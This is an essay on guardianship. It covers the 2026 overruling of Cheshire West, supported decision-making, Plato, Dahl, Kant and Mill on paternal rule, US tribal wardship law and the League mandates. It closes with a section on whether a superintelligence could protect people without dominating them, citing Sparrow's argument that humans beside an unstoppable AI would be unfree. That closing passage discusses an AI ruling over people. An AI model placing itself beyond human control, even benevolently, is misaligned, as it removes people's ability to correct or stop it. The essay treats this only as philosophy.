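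The New Law Journal's *Cheshire West test overruled* reports that after the ruling, about 400,000 people a year in England and Wales counted as deprived of their liberty. Local authorities could not keep up. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026) records 364,900 applications in that year. Authorities completed 353,935, but closed half of these without any assessment. They took 126 days on average and met the 21-day limit in only about a fifth of non-urgent cases. They approved the arrangements in 97.5% of the cases they fully assessed, which could mean that most arrangements were good or that assessors were reluctant to refuse.

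### The 2026 reversal

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a new code of practice under which people who lacked the legal capacity to choose their care could still consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. The code would have contradicted *Cheshire West*, so the region's Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether the minister could issue it. On 2 June 2026, seven judges unanimously held that he could, and overruled *Cheshire West*.

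They thought the 2014 majority had misread the European Court of Human Rights, which weighs many factors and had never adopted an acid test.

| Fact about the person | Under *Cheshire West* (2014) | Under the 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Carers supervise her continuously and would not let her leave | Enough for confinement | Relevant, but not enough |
| She does not object, though she could | Irrelevant | Counts against confinement |
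| She lives in an ordinary home | Irrelevant | Counts against confinement |
| The restrictions are for her care | Irrelevant | May count against confinement |
| She lacks legal capacity but is happy there | Cannot validly consent | May validly consent |

By these standards, MIG would probably not count as deprived of her liberty. Valid consent now requires only that a person is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt, according to paragraphs of the judgment reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*.

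Lady Hale argued that the state must check even a good arrangement, because the check is how anyone finds out whether it is good. Lord Sales and Lady Simler, who wrote the 2026 judgment, argued that judges should not stretch the definition of detention to secure a check they think people need. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* quotes their view that other laws already protect people in care. They also thought it disrespectful to ignore the views of everyone who lacks capacity just because some of them cannot express a view.

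Three charities that intervened in the case, the National Autistic Society, Mencap and Mind, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". They said it removed independent checks, advocacy and automatic legal aid, and would make abuse easier to hide. In *A gilded cage is no longer a cage*, Davidson asks whether assessors will be able to tell real consent from passive acquiescence.

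Republicans have particular reason to share that worry, because they do not think a slave's contentment shows that he needs no protection from his master. Ruth may tell visitors that she likes her care home because she does, or because she has noticed that the staff are kinder to cheerful residents. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns assessors that fear, sedation or not wanting to be a burden can keep people quiet. But it is usually the staff who have to notice that a resident may be objecting and refer the case to the local authority, and staff in a home that had frightened its residents into silence might see no reason to refer anyone.

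The judges were right that a person's view of her home should count even if she lacks capacity, but someone who likes her home may still need an outside check. Parliament could require a short annual visit to everyone under continuous supervision, whether or not they are legally detained. Lady Hale said in 2014 that the checks could be simpler.

Lower courts have begun to apply the ruling. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports a September decision about AR, a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism. Judge Burrows, who had been a junior barrister on the winning side in *Cheshire West*, accepted that AR would never be free to leave anywhere he could safely live, but still found that AR was not confined in the sense of Article 5. He also warned that a very restrictive home might go unnoticed because it had no bars on the windows.

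In October, the same judge considered what Article 8, the right to private and family life, requires for people who fall outside Article 5 (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Article 8 protections after AGNI*, 2026). By late November, a court had examined in detail how the June ruling affects hospital treatment (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI*, 2026). 39 Essex Chambers explain that nobody can appeal the June ruling to the European Court because it did not decide any individual's rights.

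### Supported decision-making

In 2026, the judges let people without legal capacity consent to where they live. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes much further. It recognizes that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make binding decisions, while mental capacity is the ability to understand and weigh a decision. Traditional guardianship takes away people's legal capacity because they lack mental capacity.

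Under *supported decision-making*, Ruth would keep her legal capacity and choose people to help her use it. If Ruth had to decide whether to sell her house, Helen might go through the offer with her on several mornings, using photographs, and see whether Ruth kept giving the same answer. Helen could then help her explain that answer to the solicitor, but Ruth would make the decision.

In its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention told states to replace substitute decision-making with support. It objected to courts removing a person's legal capacity, appointing a decision-maker against her will, or relying on an objective view of her best interests. It also rejected tests of mental capacity as discriminatory. The British test, for example, applies only to people with an impairment of the mind or brain. If two people are equally unable to weigh up a loan,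 one because of dementia and the other because he is infatuated with the borrower, only the person with dementia can lose the right to decide.

Article 12 itself does not mention substitute decision-making, and several governments reject the committee's reading. When Canada ratified the convention, it reserved the right to continue using substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. Australia declared that it understood the convention to allow the practice as a last resort.

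Spain changed its civil code to fit the convention. Law 8/2021 stopped judges from declaring adults incapable and abolished full guardianship for them. The main court-ordered measure is now a *curatela*, in which a curator helps the person decide and must respect her will, wishes and preferences. A judge can let the curator decide for her only in exceptional cases, and must normally review the arrangement at least every three years. If Daniel were Ruth's curator, he would have to justify any power to act in her place rather than receive it automatically.

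Days after the law came into force in September 2021, Spain's Supreme Court imposed a *curatela* on a man against his will. He had filled his home with rubbish and denied that he needed help, and the judges reasoned that his disorder prevented him from seeing his condition. This resembles soft paternalism and is hard to reconcile with the committee's view. But leaving him alone would have meant treating his refusal as a considered choice when it may have been a symptom of his disorder.

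### Whether substitute decisions can ever end

Some people's wishes cannot be known. If Ruth were in a coma, Helen and Daniel could consider what she had said about hospitals and what she had cared about. There is no such evidence for a woman who has had profound brain damage since birth and has never communicated a preference that anyone could interpret, but somebody still has to decide whether she should have a risky operation.

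The UN committee says decisions should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than best interests. This matters for Ruth because Daniel would have to consider her life rather than what would suit most patients. For the woman with brain damage, there may be almost nothing to interpret. Two honest supporters could reach opposite conclusions about the operation, and neither could cite anything she wanted.

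Defenders of Article 12 have tried to provide for such cases. Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner (2010), in *A New Paradigm for Protecting Autonomy and the Right to Legal Capacity*, propose a "facilitated" status for people whose will nobody can determine, even with support. A facilitator would decide for them, guided by whatever is known about them. Colombia, which replaced guardianship with support in 2019, similarly lets a judge appoint a supporter for someone who cannot make her wishes known by any means.

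Critics reply that this is substitute decision-making under another name, and they are right about the woman with brain damage. But the number of people the exception covers matters more than its name. A system that lets others decide only after every attempt at communication has failed will leave far more people in charge of their lives than one that starts from a diagnosis.

A different problem arises when someone's known wishes conflict. Ruth has always said she never wants to be a burden on her family, but now she begs Daniel to let her live with him. The psychiatrist George Szmukler (2017), in *The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, thinks that when a person's present preferences conflict with her will, meaning her settled values, her will should normally take priority. Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human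 rights*, fear that a total ban on substitute decisions would leave people with acute mental illness without treatment they need, and that some of them might die as a result.

Szmukler's distinction is useful for someone with a passing psychosis, because she can say afterwards whether her doctors were right about her will. People with dementia, like Ruth, rarely recover enough to do that. If Daniel follows her old values, he could make her miserable for a principle she no longer remembers.

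Support also gives the supporter power. If Ruth's speech deteriorates until only Helen can understand her, Helen could misreport her wishes without anyone else knowing. Helen might then have as much control as a guardian without having to file accounts. Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, including regular independent review. It would help if a second person learned to communicate with Ruth.

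The woman with brain damage cannot ask for a review, whatever the law calls the person who decides for her. Clyde & Co's *Cheshire West no more* says the definition of deprivation of liberty now excludes some people, such as those who are unconscious or minimally conscious. They especially need a check that starts automatically, because a carer might make a mistake about them without anyone objecting.

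### What the outcome studies show

Courts could hardly assign guardians at random, so the best experiments concern related kinds of help. *A Research and Demonstration Project of Protective Services* (Blenkner, Bloom and Nielsen, 1971) studied older people in Cleveland living at home but struggling to look after themselves. It randomly assigned 76 to intensive help from social workers, who could bring in doctors, lawyers and home aides or arrange a move to an institution, and 88 to the usual services. A larger share of the group given intensive help ended up in institutions, and a larger share died. Later researchers argued that this group had been frailer from the start, which might explain the deaths. The trial is old and did not isolate guardianship, but its results are a reason not to assume that more protection makes people safer.

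Better trials have tested letting psychiatric patients plan ahead. In a *joint crisis plan*, a patient and the staff, helped by an independent facilitator, write down what should happen if the patient relapses. *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial that randomly assigned 160 people with psychosis or bipolar disorder to have a plan or not. Over fifteen months, doctors used compulsory powers on 13% of those with a plan and 27% of those without one.

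A larger trial did not repeat this success. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment for people with psychosis*, assigned 569 people to receive a plan or not. They found that 18% of those with plans and 20% of those without were compulsorily admitted, a difference that could easily be chance. This trial deserves more weight than the smaller one, though some clinical teams did not carry out the planning properly. The plans did not bind staff, so a patient's influence still depended on how seriously her team took the plan.

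There is much less evidence on supported decision-making as a replacement for guardianship. *Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell, 2013) found very little evidence that supporters help people make their own decisions rather than steering them. *Supported Decision Making Pilot* (Pell and Mulkern, 2016) evaluated a Massachusetts project that helped nine adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities choose supporters. The participants made their own decisions and reported more confidence, and the evaluators found no sign that supporters had abused them. But there was no comparison group, and all nine had people they trusted who were willing to help, whereas a widow who has outlived her friends may have nobody to choose.

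## Guardians over citizens and colonised peoples

A judge has to hear evidence about Ruth herself before taking away her right to manage her own money. Philosophers and governments have claimed that whole populations need guardians too, usually without considering evidence about any individual. Some made this claim about their fellow citizens, and others about peoples their country had conquered.

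### Plato's guardians

In Plato's *Republic*, a small class of men and women rules the city because they understand what is good for it. Plato compares ruling to navigation and medicine, which sensible people leave to those who have learned them. The political scientist Robert Dahl considered this idea the main rival to democracy. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, calls it guardianship, and in a lecture given in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (1985), he describes what guardians would need. They would have to understand what the public good is, know how to bring it about, and have the virtue to pursue it instead of their own advantage. The argument then goes:

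1. Governing well takes moral understanding, virtue and technical skill.
2. Only a few people have all three, or could acquire them.
3. Those who would govern well should govern.
4. Therefore those few should rule.

The case for guardianship is compatible with a belief in human equality, because a guardian can agree that everyone's interests count equally and still claim to know better than most people how to serve them. In a passage quoted in Baku Research Institute's *Democracy or Epistocracy*, Dahl accepted that guardianship would be desirable if guardians really were best at giving everyone's good equal consideration.

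Plato knew that armed guardians might turn on the citizens, as badly trained dogs turn on the sheep. He therefore denied them private property and made future rulers study and serve in lesser posts until they were fifty. But nobody outside the guardian class could enforce these rules. When Socrates says that guardians must not get drunk, his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be ridiculous for a guardian to need a guardian.

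### Dahl's replies

Dahl agrees that governing takes moral understanding, virtue and skill, but doubts that anyone could assemble a group with enough of all three. Almost every important policy requires a moral judgement, because good aims conflict. Benefits for the old may burden the young, and saving a forest may put loggers out of work. Experts can estimate those harms, but that does not qualify them to decide which are worth accepting.

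He illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Most people choose the first programme. When the experimenters describe the same outcomes in terms of deaths, most people choose the second, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. This is good evidence against trusting experts to weigh risks consistently, but it doesn't show that voters would do better, since they switch too.

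Dahl's main example is nuclear weapons, which seem ideal for guardians because so few people understand them. Strategists may be able to predict how many people a retaliatory strike would kill, but they have no special insight into whether it would be right to kill them after their own cities had been destroyed. The experts weren't especially good at the technical part either. In 1982, the American headquarters responsible for warning of a missile attack still had no reliable emergency power supply. The official who looked after the president's briefcase of launch codes from Lyndon Johnson's time to Jimmy Carter's recalled that no president could have opened it himself.

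Dahl thinks that even if experts did know best, we should take their advice without letting them rule us. A patient may do whatever her doctor recommends, but she can still refuse treatment or change doctors. Citizens who hand their government to guardians can take it back only by revolution, so Dahl says they have alienated their authority rather than delegated it.

Knowledge also does not make people honest. Dahl quotes Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and adds that people who report to an unchecked ruler tend to tell him what he wants to hear. A ruler who began with excellent judgement could therefore lose it while still meaning well.

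Finally, somebody has to choose the guardians. If the first ones pick their successors, rule by the talented may turn into rule by a few families. If somebody else picks them, that person must be wise enough to recognize wisdom in others. Dahl also asks how anyone would dismiss a guardian who turned out badly. He concludes that no adults are so clearly better qualified than others that they should have complete and final authority. He would let a guardian take charge of an individual adult only after an independent body, such as a court, had found that she could not look after herself.

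### A critic's answer

Nikolai Shaveko, a Russian legal scholar, thinks these replies prove much less than Dahl supposes. In *Демократия и содержательная справедливость* ("Democracy and Substantive Justice"), Shaveko (2024) reads Dahl as denying that there are moral truths for experts to know. Shaveko argues that even if there are none, it does not follow that the majority should decide, and that if there are some, people who have spent years studying moral questions probably understand them better than others do.

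Shaveko agrees that rulers need checks, but asks why the public should provide them. Different parts of an elite could check one another, and voters can be as selfish as rulers. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Carlos Nino, in which the residents of a block of flats unfairly make the man on the ground floor pay for repairing the lift, by a vote that everyone else supports.

On how to select guardians, Shaveko points out that physicists decide who is a competent physicist and that doctors need a licence, which they don't get by public vote. He also cites the argument that it would be enough to identify the least capable 10 or 20% of the population and keep them out of politics, rather than find the wisest 0.1%.

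Shaveko is right that Dahl's arguments do not show that the people are wise. But a medical licence permits a doctor to offer treatment, and in most cases the patient may still refuse it. He mentions compulsory psychiatric treatment as an exception, yet courts and tribunals have had to watch doctors most closely there. Excluding the least capable voters also requires somebody to write a test. In the American South under segregation, white registrars used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting and decided for themselves who had passed.

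Like Ruth's co-guardians, elites that check one another make some abuses less likely, but they may all have the same reason to keep everyone else out. Shaveko admits that separating their powers would not rule out a conspiracy among them. Dahl answers that people with no vote seldom have anyone to speak for them, and he quotes Mill's question whether Parliament ever looked at an issue "with the eyes of a workingman". Workers' interests could suffer in that Parliament even if none of its members were wicked.

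### Kant against paternal government

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Immanuel Kant objects to guardianship even when the ruler is kind. He imagines a government that treats its subjects as a loving father treats his children. They would have to wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and rely on his kindness for wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He argues that people disagree about what happiness is, so nobody may force their own idea of it on a person who leaves others equally free to pursue theirs.

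Kant's objection to guardians, unlike Dahl's, does not depend on their being ignorant or corrupt. He thinks a paternal ruler who was right about what makes everyone happy would still be a despot. Locke had held that parents have power over their children only until the children can reason, and Kant similarly objects that a paternal government treats grown men as immature children.

Kant's own alternative, which he calls patriotic government, gives citizens less protection than one might expect. The ruler must make laws that a whole people could agree to, but need not ask whether they do. Nobody may coerce him, because that would start the endless regress that Hobbes described. Kant also denied the vote to women, servants and most labourers. A republican would say that Kant's citizens still depend on the ruler's willingness to respect their rights, even though they no longer depend on his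 view of their happiness.

Kant had noticed earlier that guardians can produce the immaturity they claim to find. In *A response to the question What is Enlightenment* (1784), he describes a public that its guardians have put under a yoke. If some of these guardians stir up the public, it may later force even the enlightened ones to stay under the yoke. The guardians could then cite the public's own wishes as proof that it was not ready for anything else.

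### Mill's exception

John Stuart Mill opposed compelling adults for their own good at least as strongly as Kant did, but the liberty principle in *On Liberty* protects only members of "a civilised community", which for Mill excluded most of the world. He considered the excluded societies to be in their "nonage", or legal childhood, and wrote that despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it aimed to improve them and succeeded.

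This exception follows from the way Mill defends liberty. He says that utility, meaning people's permanent interests as progressive beings, settles every ethical question, and that he does not rely on any abstract right. Liberty serves those interests because people can improve through free and equal discussion. If a society could not improve that way, the reason for leaving its members free would not apply. Mill also makes the factual claim that such societies exist.

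One can therefore reject the exception by denying the factual claim behind it, which is very doubtful. Indians had been debating law, religion and government for more than two thousand years before the East India Company arrived. But as long as the case for liberty depends on its results, somebody can always claim to have found people for whom the results would be bad. Kant's version leaves less room for this, though he too limits his claim to people "capable of possessing rights", and a colonial official could have used that phrase to justify the same exception.

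In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, Mill grants the peoples he calls barbarous one right as a nation, the right to whatever treatment will soonest prepare them to become one. Chiu and Taylor argue in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011) that he took this seriously and had a detailed plan. Under this plan, the despot must first teach obedience and steady work. He should then replace his personal commands with general laws and give peasants secure land at fixed rents, so that they learn to plan ahead. Next he should encourage them to resist local tyrants and invite their representatives to advise him, until the people can govern without him.

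Chiu and Taylor defend the plan against the charge that it was a crude excuse for empire, but they argue that Mill never adequately explains why a despot would work towards his own removal. A king competing with his nobles might have to give his subjects some power to win their support. A foreign government doesn't need that support and has less sympathy with the people it rules. Mill saw the problem clearly in marriage, where he thought unchecked power corrupted even husbands who loved their wives.

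He also saw a good deal of it in India. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he writes that responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government, while responsibility to somebody else "is as likely to produce evil as good". British voters knew almost nothing about India. Their attention went to English settlers, who had friends at home and newspapers to complain to. In Mill's view, these settlers treated the inhabitants as dirt under their feet.

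Mill's solution was to leave India to the trained officials of the East India Company, because they had "no duty to perform except to the governed". He had worked for the Company for thirty-five years, and Parliament had ended its rule in 1858 over his objections. But having no other duty does not give officials a reason to perform their duty to the governed. In Bengal, Company officials mistook hereditary rent collectors for a landed gentry and made them landlords, which Mill considered a disaster for the peasants. The peasants could not vote the officials out or take the land back.

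Chiu and Taylor also quote Mill on what happened when Britain protected Indian princes from invasion and revolt. Fear of their enemies and subjects had been the only check on these princes. Once British troops removed that fear, some princes plundered their countries and others stopped governing altogether. Mill held England morally accountable for half a century of this misrule. He concluded that Britain should rule directly, though his account is at least as good an argument for not defending a ruler against the people he oppresses.

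### Wards of the nation

The United States turned the language of guardianship into constitutional law. In the late 1820s Georgia passed laws that abolished the Cherokee government and made it a crime for Cherokees to govern themselves. The Cherokees, who had signed treaties with the United States, asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia. They argued that they could bring the case directly to the Court because they were a foreign state.

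In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the tribes were "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". Since they were not foreign states, the Court could not hear the case. The comparison therefore entered the law as part of a reason for not protecting the tribes.

Marshall soon took a different view of protection. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) he held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. A weak state, he wrote, may accept a stronger one's protection "without stripping itself of the right of government". On this view, the United States had promised to keep others out but had gained no right to rule. Georgia ignored the judgment, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 federal soldiers forced the Cherokees west, and thousands died.

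Half a century later, the Court chose to treat tribes as wards rather than as protected states. In 1883 it had held that federal courts could not try Crow Dog, a Lakota man, for killing a Lakota chief. Under a settlement made by his people, Crow Dog's family had already given the victim's family $600, eight horses and a blanket. Congress responded to the ruling by making murder and six other crimes on reservations federal offences. Two men charged with a killing on a reservation in California then argued that Congress had no power to pass the law.

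In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court upheld the Major Crimes Act, which let federal courts try Native Americans for serious crimes committed on reservations. The justices agreed that the obvious source of authority, Congress's power to regulate commerce with the tribes, did not cover such a law. They relied instead on the tribes' position as "wards of the nation", weak and helpless largely because of how the federal government had dealt with them. From this weakness, they wrote, "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power".

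That inference is invalid as it stands. If I have a duty to protect someone, I may need some power to do it, but the duty does not determine how much, or establish that I may use it without her consent. The justices also acknowledged that the guardian had caused much of the weakness. Daniel would reason the same way if he undermined Ruth's confidence for years and then claimed control of her savings because she could no longer cope.

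Congress used its power to break up the reservations. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, officials divided tribal land into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government could buy the remaining land and open it to settlers. It was to hold each plot in trust for twenty-five years so that the owner could not be cheated out of it while he learned to farm. Many supporters of the policy sincerely believed that private property would save Native Americans from destitution.

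The Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches of the southern plains seemed to have better protection than most. An 1867 treaty barred anyone from taking any of their common reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. Federal commissioners collected signatures in 1892, and Congress opened the reservation to settlers in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, alleging that too few men had signed and that the commissioners had deceived those who did.

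The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), relying on the passage about wardship from *Kagama*. It held that Congress could break the treaty, and that its authority over the tribes was a political power "not subject to be controlled by the judicial department of the government". The Court said that judges had to presume Congress had acted in perfect good faith, and that the Kiowas should take any complaint to Congress. By then, settlers had moved onto about two million acres of the reservation.

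An ordinary guardian has to file accounts because courts do not presume his good faith. Here Congress gained a guardian's powers by being called a guardian, but escaped the supervision that normally comes with them because its good faith was presumed. Native nations could not vote Congress out either, since most of their members were not yet citizens.

Native American landholdings fell by 65%, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress stopped allotment, the division of tribal land into individual plots. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were ceded or declared "surplus". Individual owners lost about 27 million more, often after the government ended its trust over their plots. From 1906, officials could end a trust early for any owner they judged competent. The land then became taxable, and many owners lost it to unpaid taxes, debts or swindlers. In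 1917 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs began treating most adults with less than half Native ancestry as competent without examining them. A guardian can thus abuse its power by declaring a ward competent too soon, as well as by refusing to do so.

### What remains of the doctrine

Courts no longer refuse all review. In 1980 the Supreme Court declined to presume that Congress had acted in good faith when it took the Black Hills from the Sioux, and upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In 2009 the government agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit led by Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker. The lawsuit was over the government's failure to account for money it held in trust for individual Native Americans, much of it income from allotted land.

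Congress still has plenary, or full, power over the tribes' internal affairs. According to SCOTUSblog's *Conservative justices question the foundation of U.S. colonial rule*, it could still dissolve a tribe on its own authority, for any reason or none. On 10 November 2025 the Supreme Court declined a request to reconsider *Kagama*. Gorsuch (2025), joined by Justice Thomas, dissented in *Quentin Veneno, Jr. v. United States*, writing that the theory of plenary power "should make this Court blush" and has no basis in the Constitution.

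US courts have been less willing to enforce the federal government's duty to protect tribes than to uphold the power that supposedly comes from it. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the United States did not have to take active steps to secure water for the Navajos, because no treaty or law expressly required it.

Still, getting rid of the power would have drawbacks. *The Court's Blush* (Schulzke, 2025) discusses how it has lasted from *Kagama* to the present. In 2023 the Supreme Court relied on Congress's broad authority when it upheld the Indian Child Welfare Act, which makes it harder for state agencies to take Native children away from their families and tribes. Before Congress passed the law in 1978, surveys had found that between a quarter and a third of Native children were living apart from their families. The states were a danger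 to the tribes in 1831 too. Congress could keep the power to restrain the states while giving up the power to overrule the tribes, which is roughly what Marshall described in *Worcester*. But a later Congress could take back the power it gave up, unless the courts or a constitutional amendment prevented it.

### From the sacred trust to Resolution 1514

After the First World War, the victors applied the idea of guardianship to the colonies they had taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) concerned peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. It called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilisation" and put them under the tutelage of "advanced nations", known as mandatories.

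The mandates came in three classes. Article 22 provisionally recognized some former Ottoman communities as independent nations that needed advice until they could stand alone. Most of the African territories got no such recognition, though the mandatory power had to suppress the slave trade and allow freedom of religion. South West Africa and the Pacific islands could be governed as part of the mandatory power's own territory. Under the Covenant, the wishes of the former Ottoman communities had to be a principal consideration in choosing the mandatory power. An American commission found in 1919 that most Syrians it heard from wanted independence and strongly opposed French rule. France received the mandate for Syria and bombarded Damascus when Syrians rebelled in 1925.

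Unlike Congress, mandatory powers had to report every year to a Permanent Mandates Commission. But most of its members came from countries with colonies. The commission did not visit the territories, and inhabitants had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. It could embarrass a mandatory power but not remove it. Iraq was the only mandate to become independent before the Second World War, in 1932, and Britain kept its air bases there.

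The United Nations improved the checks when it took over most of the remaining mandates. Its Trusteeship Council could hear petitioners in person and send missions, and half its members administered no trust territory. A mission to Tanganyika in 1954 suggested that the country could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain objected to setting any such timetable. Tanganyika became independent in 1961.

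South Africa refused to put South West Africa under the new UN trusteeship system. Ethiopia and Liberia sued it as former members of the League, complaining among other things that it had imposed apartheid there. In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed the case, on its president's casting vote, because the two countries had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The inhabitants could not sue either, since only states can bring cases to that court. So no one could enforce South Africa's trust there. The territory became independent, as Namibia, in 1990.

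By 1960 many former colonies had joined the United Nations, and they rejected the whole approach. On 14 December that year, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States were among the nine countries that abstained. The resolution condemned "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" and called for immediate steps to transfer power. It also declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

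Defenders of gradual independence could point to the Congo, which became independent from Belgium in June 1960 with a handful of university graduates and no African officers in its army. Within two weeks the army had mutinied and a province had seceded. Preparation clearly mattered, but Belgium had governed the Congo for fifty-two years, and its officials had decided how many Congolese would go to university or command troops. If a lack of preparation justified longer tutelage, the guardians who did the least to prepare people for independence would be entitled to rule them the longest.

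The resolution solved this problem the way most countries do for children. Ella will become an adult at eighteen whether or not Daniel thinks she is ready, so he gains nothing by keeping her ignorant. These countries accept that some eighteen-year-olds are unready because the alternative would be to let parents or officials decide when each child becomes an adult.

The UN General Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonial independence did much less for peoples living inside an existing state. The day after adopting it, the Assembly defined colonies, for the purpose of reporting to the United Nations, as territories geographically separate from the country that ruled them. Native nations in the United States did not fit that definition, which helps explain how a doctrine of wardship could outlive the colonial empires.

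### How to recognize a failing guardian

These arrangements had different legal forms, but they went wrong in similar ways.

| Guardian | Who judged readiness | What the guardian's side gained | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | British officials and Parliament | Revenue, trade and well-paid posts | A Parliament that Indians did not elect |
| United States, under allotment | Congress and federal officials | Land for settlers | Congress itself |
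| League mandatories | The mandatory, with the League's agreement | Territory, bases and prestige | A commission drawn mostly from colonial countries |

The guardian judged whether its ward was ready for release, although it could gain from the decision. It usually gained by delaying release, but under allotment it could also gain by releasing people early. An honest official might not notice that this interest affected his judgment. If he expected to find ignorance, he could always find some, and he had no standard for how much should disqualify a person.

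The guardian also answered to people like itself. This is a problem even when those people are sincere, well informed and strict about the things they notice. Members of the Mandates Commission criticized brutality but seldom questioned whether Europeans should be governing Africans at all. Someone from the governed population would have been much more likely to raise that question.

A weaker people can be protected and still, like the weak state Marshall describes, keep their own government and complain when the protector breaks the terms. A guardian who says that a people cannot yet judge their own interests has a reason to dismiss such complaints, and so loses the best evidence that he is failing.

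### What autocrats have achieved

Defenders of benevolent dictators often argue from results rather than theory. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore until 1990, tolerated little opposition, and income per head rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to about $12,000 by 1990. But Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965, presented himself as the father of his nation, and real income per head had fallen by more than half by the time he lost power in 1997.

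Judging autocracy only by its successes makes it look better than it is. Suppose that nine of a hundred autocracies grow spectacularly, along with one of fifty democracies. Then autocracies make up 90% of the spectacular successes, but an autocracy has only a 9% chance of being one. The economist William Easterly has criticized admirers of benevolent autocrats for confusing these two probabilities.

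In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) measured how individual rulers affect economic growth by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths should have little to do with the economy. Growth often changed after an autocrat died, but they found no clear effect when a democratic leader did. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, which would make a country about 35% richer over twenty years. A leader one standard deviation worse than average does comparable damage, and people under an autocracy have no regular way to replace him.

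Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They found that autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast appeared about as often as chance would predict, while those whose countries grew unusually slowly appeared more often than that. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a very poor measure of the leader's own contribution. It is therefore hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether a guardian ruled wisely or was lucky.

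Democracies have done better on average. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) used data from 175 countries between 1960 and 2010 to estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% over twenty-five years. Countries do not become democracies at random, so this estimate is less secure than one from an experiment, though the paper accounts for the economic slumps that often come just before a dictator falls.

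None of these studies can measure benevolence, and a ruler could care about his people and still make them poorer. The studies measure income, which would not settle the matter for Kant or a republican. But guardians usually ask for power by claiming they will get better results, and the evidence gives people no good reason to expect this from an untried autocrat.

The results may be worse than they look, because autocrats have more control over their statistics. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures with satellite measurements of night-time light, which tends to increase as economies grow. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy that grew by 2% would report 2.7%.

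## Whether a superintelligent AI could protect people without dominating them

Much of the case against human guardians is that they are often ignorant or corrupt. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person at almost everything, might be neither. If it knew how to cure most diseases and prevent most wars, and its makers had given it a real concern for people, Dahl's doubts about finding wise and honest rulers would be much weaker. But the objection to kind masters would still apply.

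In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that this objection is enough. He started from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. Some people like the idea, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who has said that we would want to be the family pet and have someone look after us. Sparrow thinks that a kind owner's pets are still pets, and that people should not want to become pets.

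In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) disagrees with Sparrow but explains why it matters how good the best case is. Most of us board planes although they sometimes crash, because we expect to arrive safely. If the best we could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, we would stay at home without asking how likely a crash was. Similarly, if life would be bad even under a friendly superintelligence, and the alternatives are no worse, we can decide not to build one without working out how likely it is to be unfriendly.

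### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies Pettit's account of freedom to humanity as a whole:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice.
2. Such power is compatible with people's freedom only if they can stop it.
3. People could not stop a superintelligence.
4. Therefore people living beside one would be unfree, even if it never harmed them.

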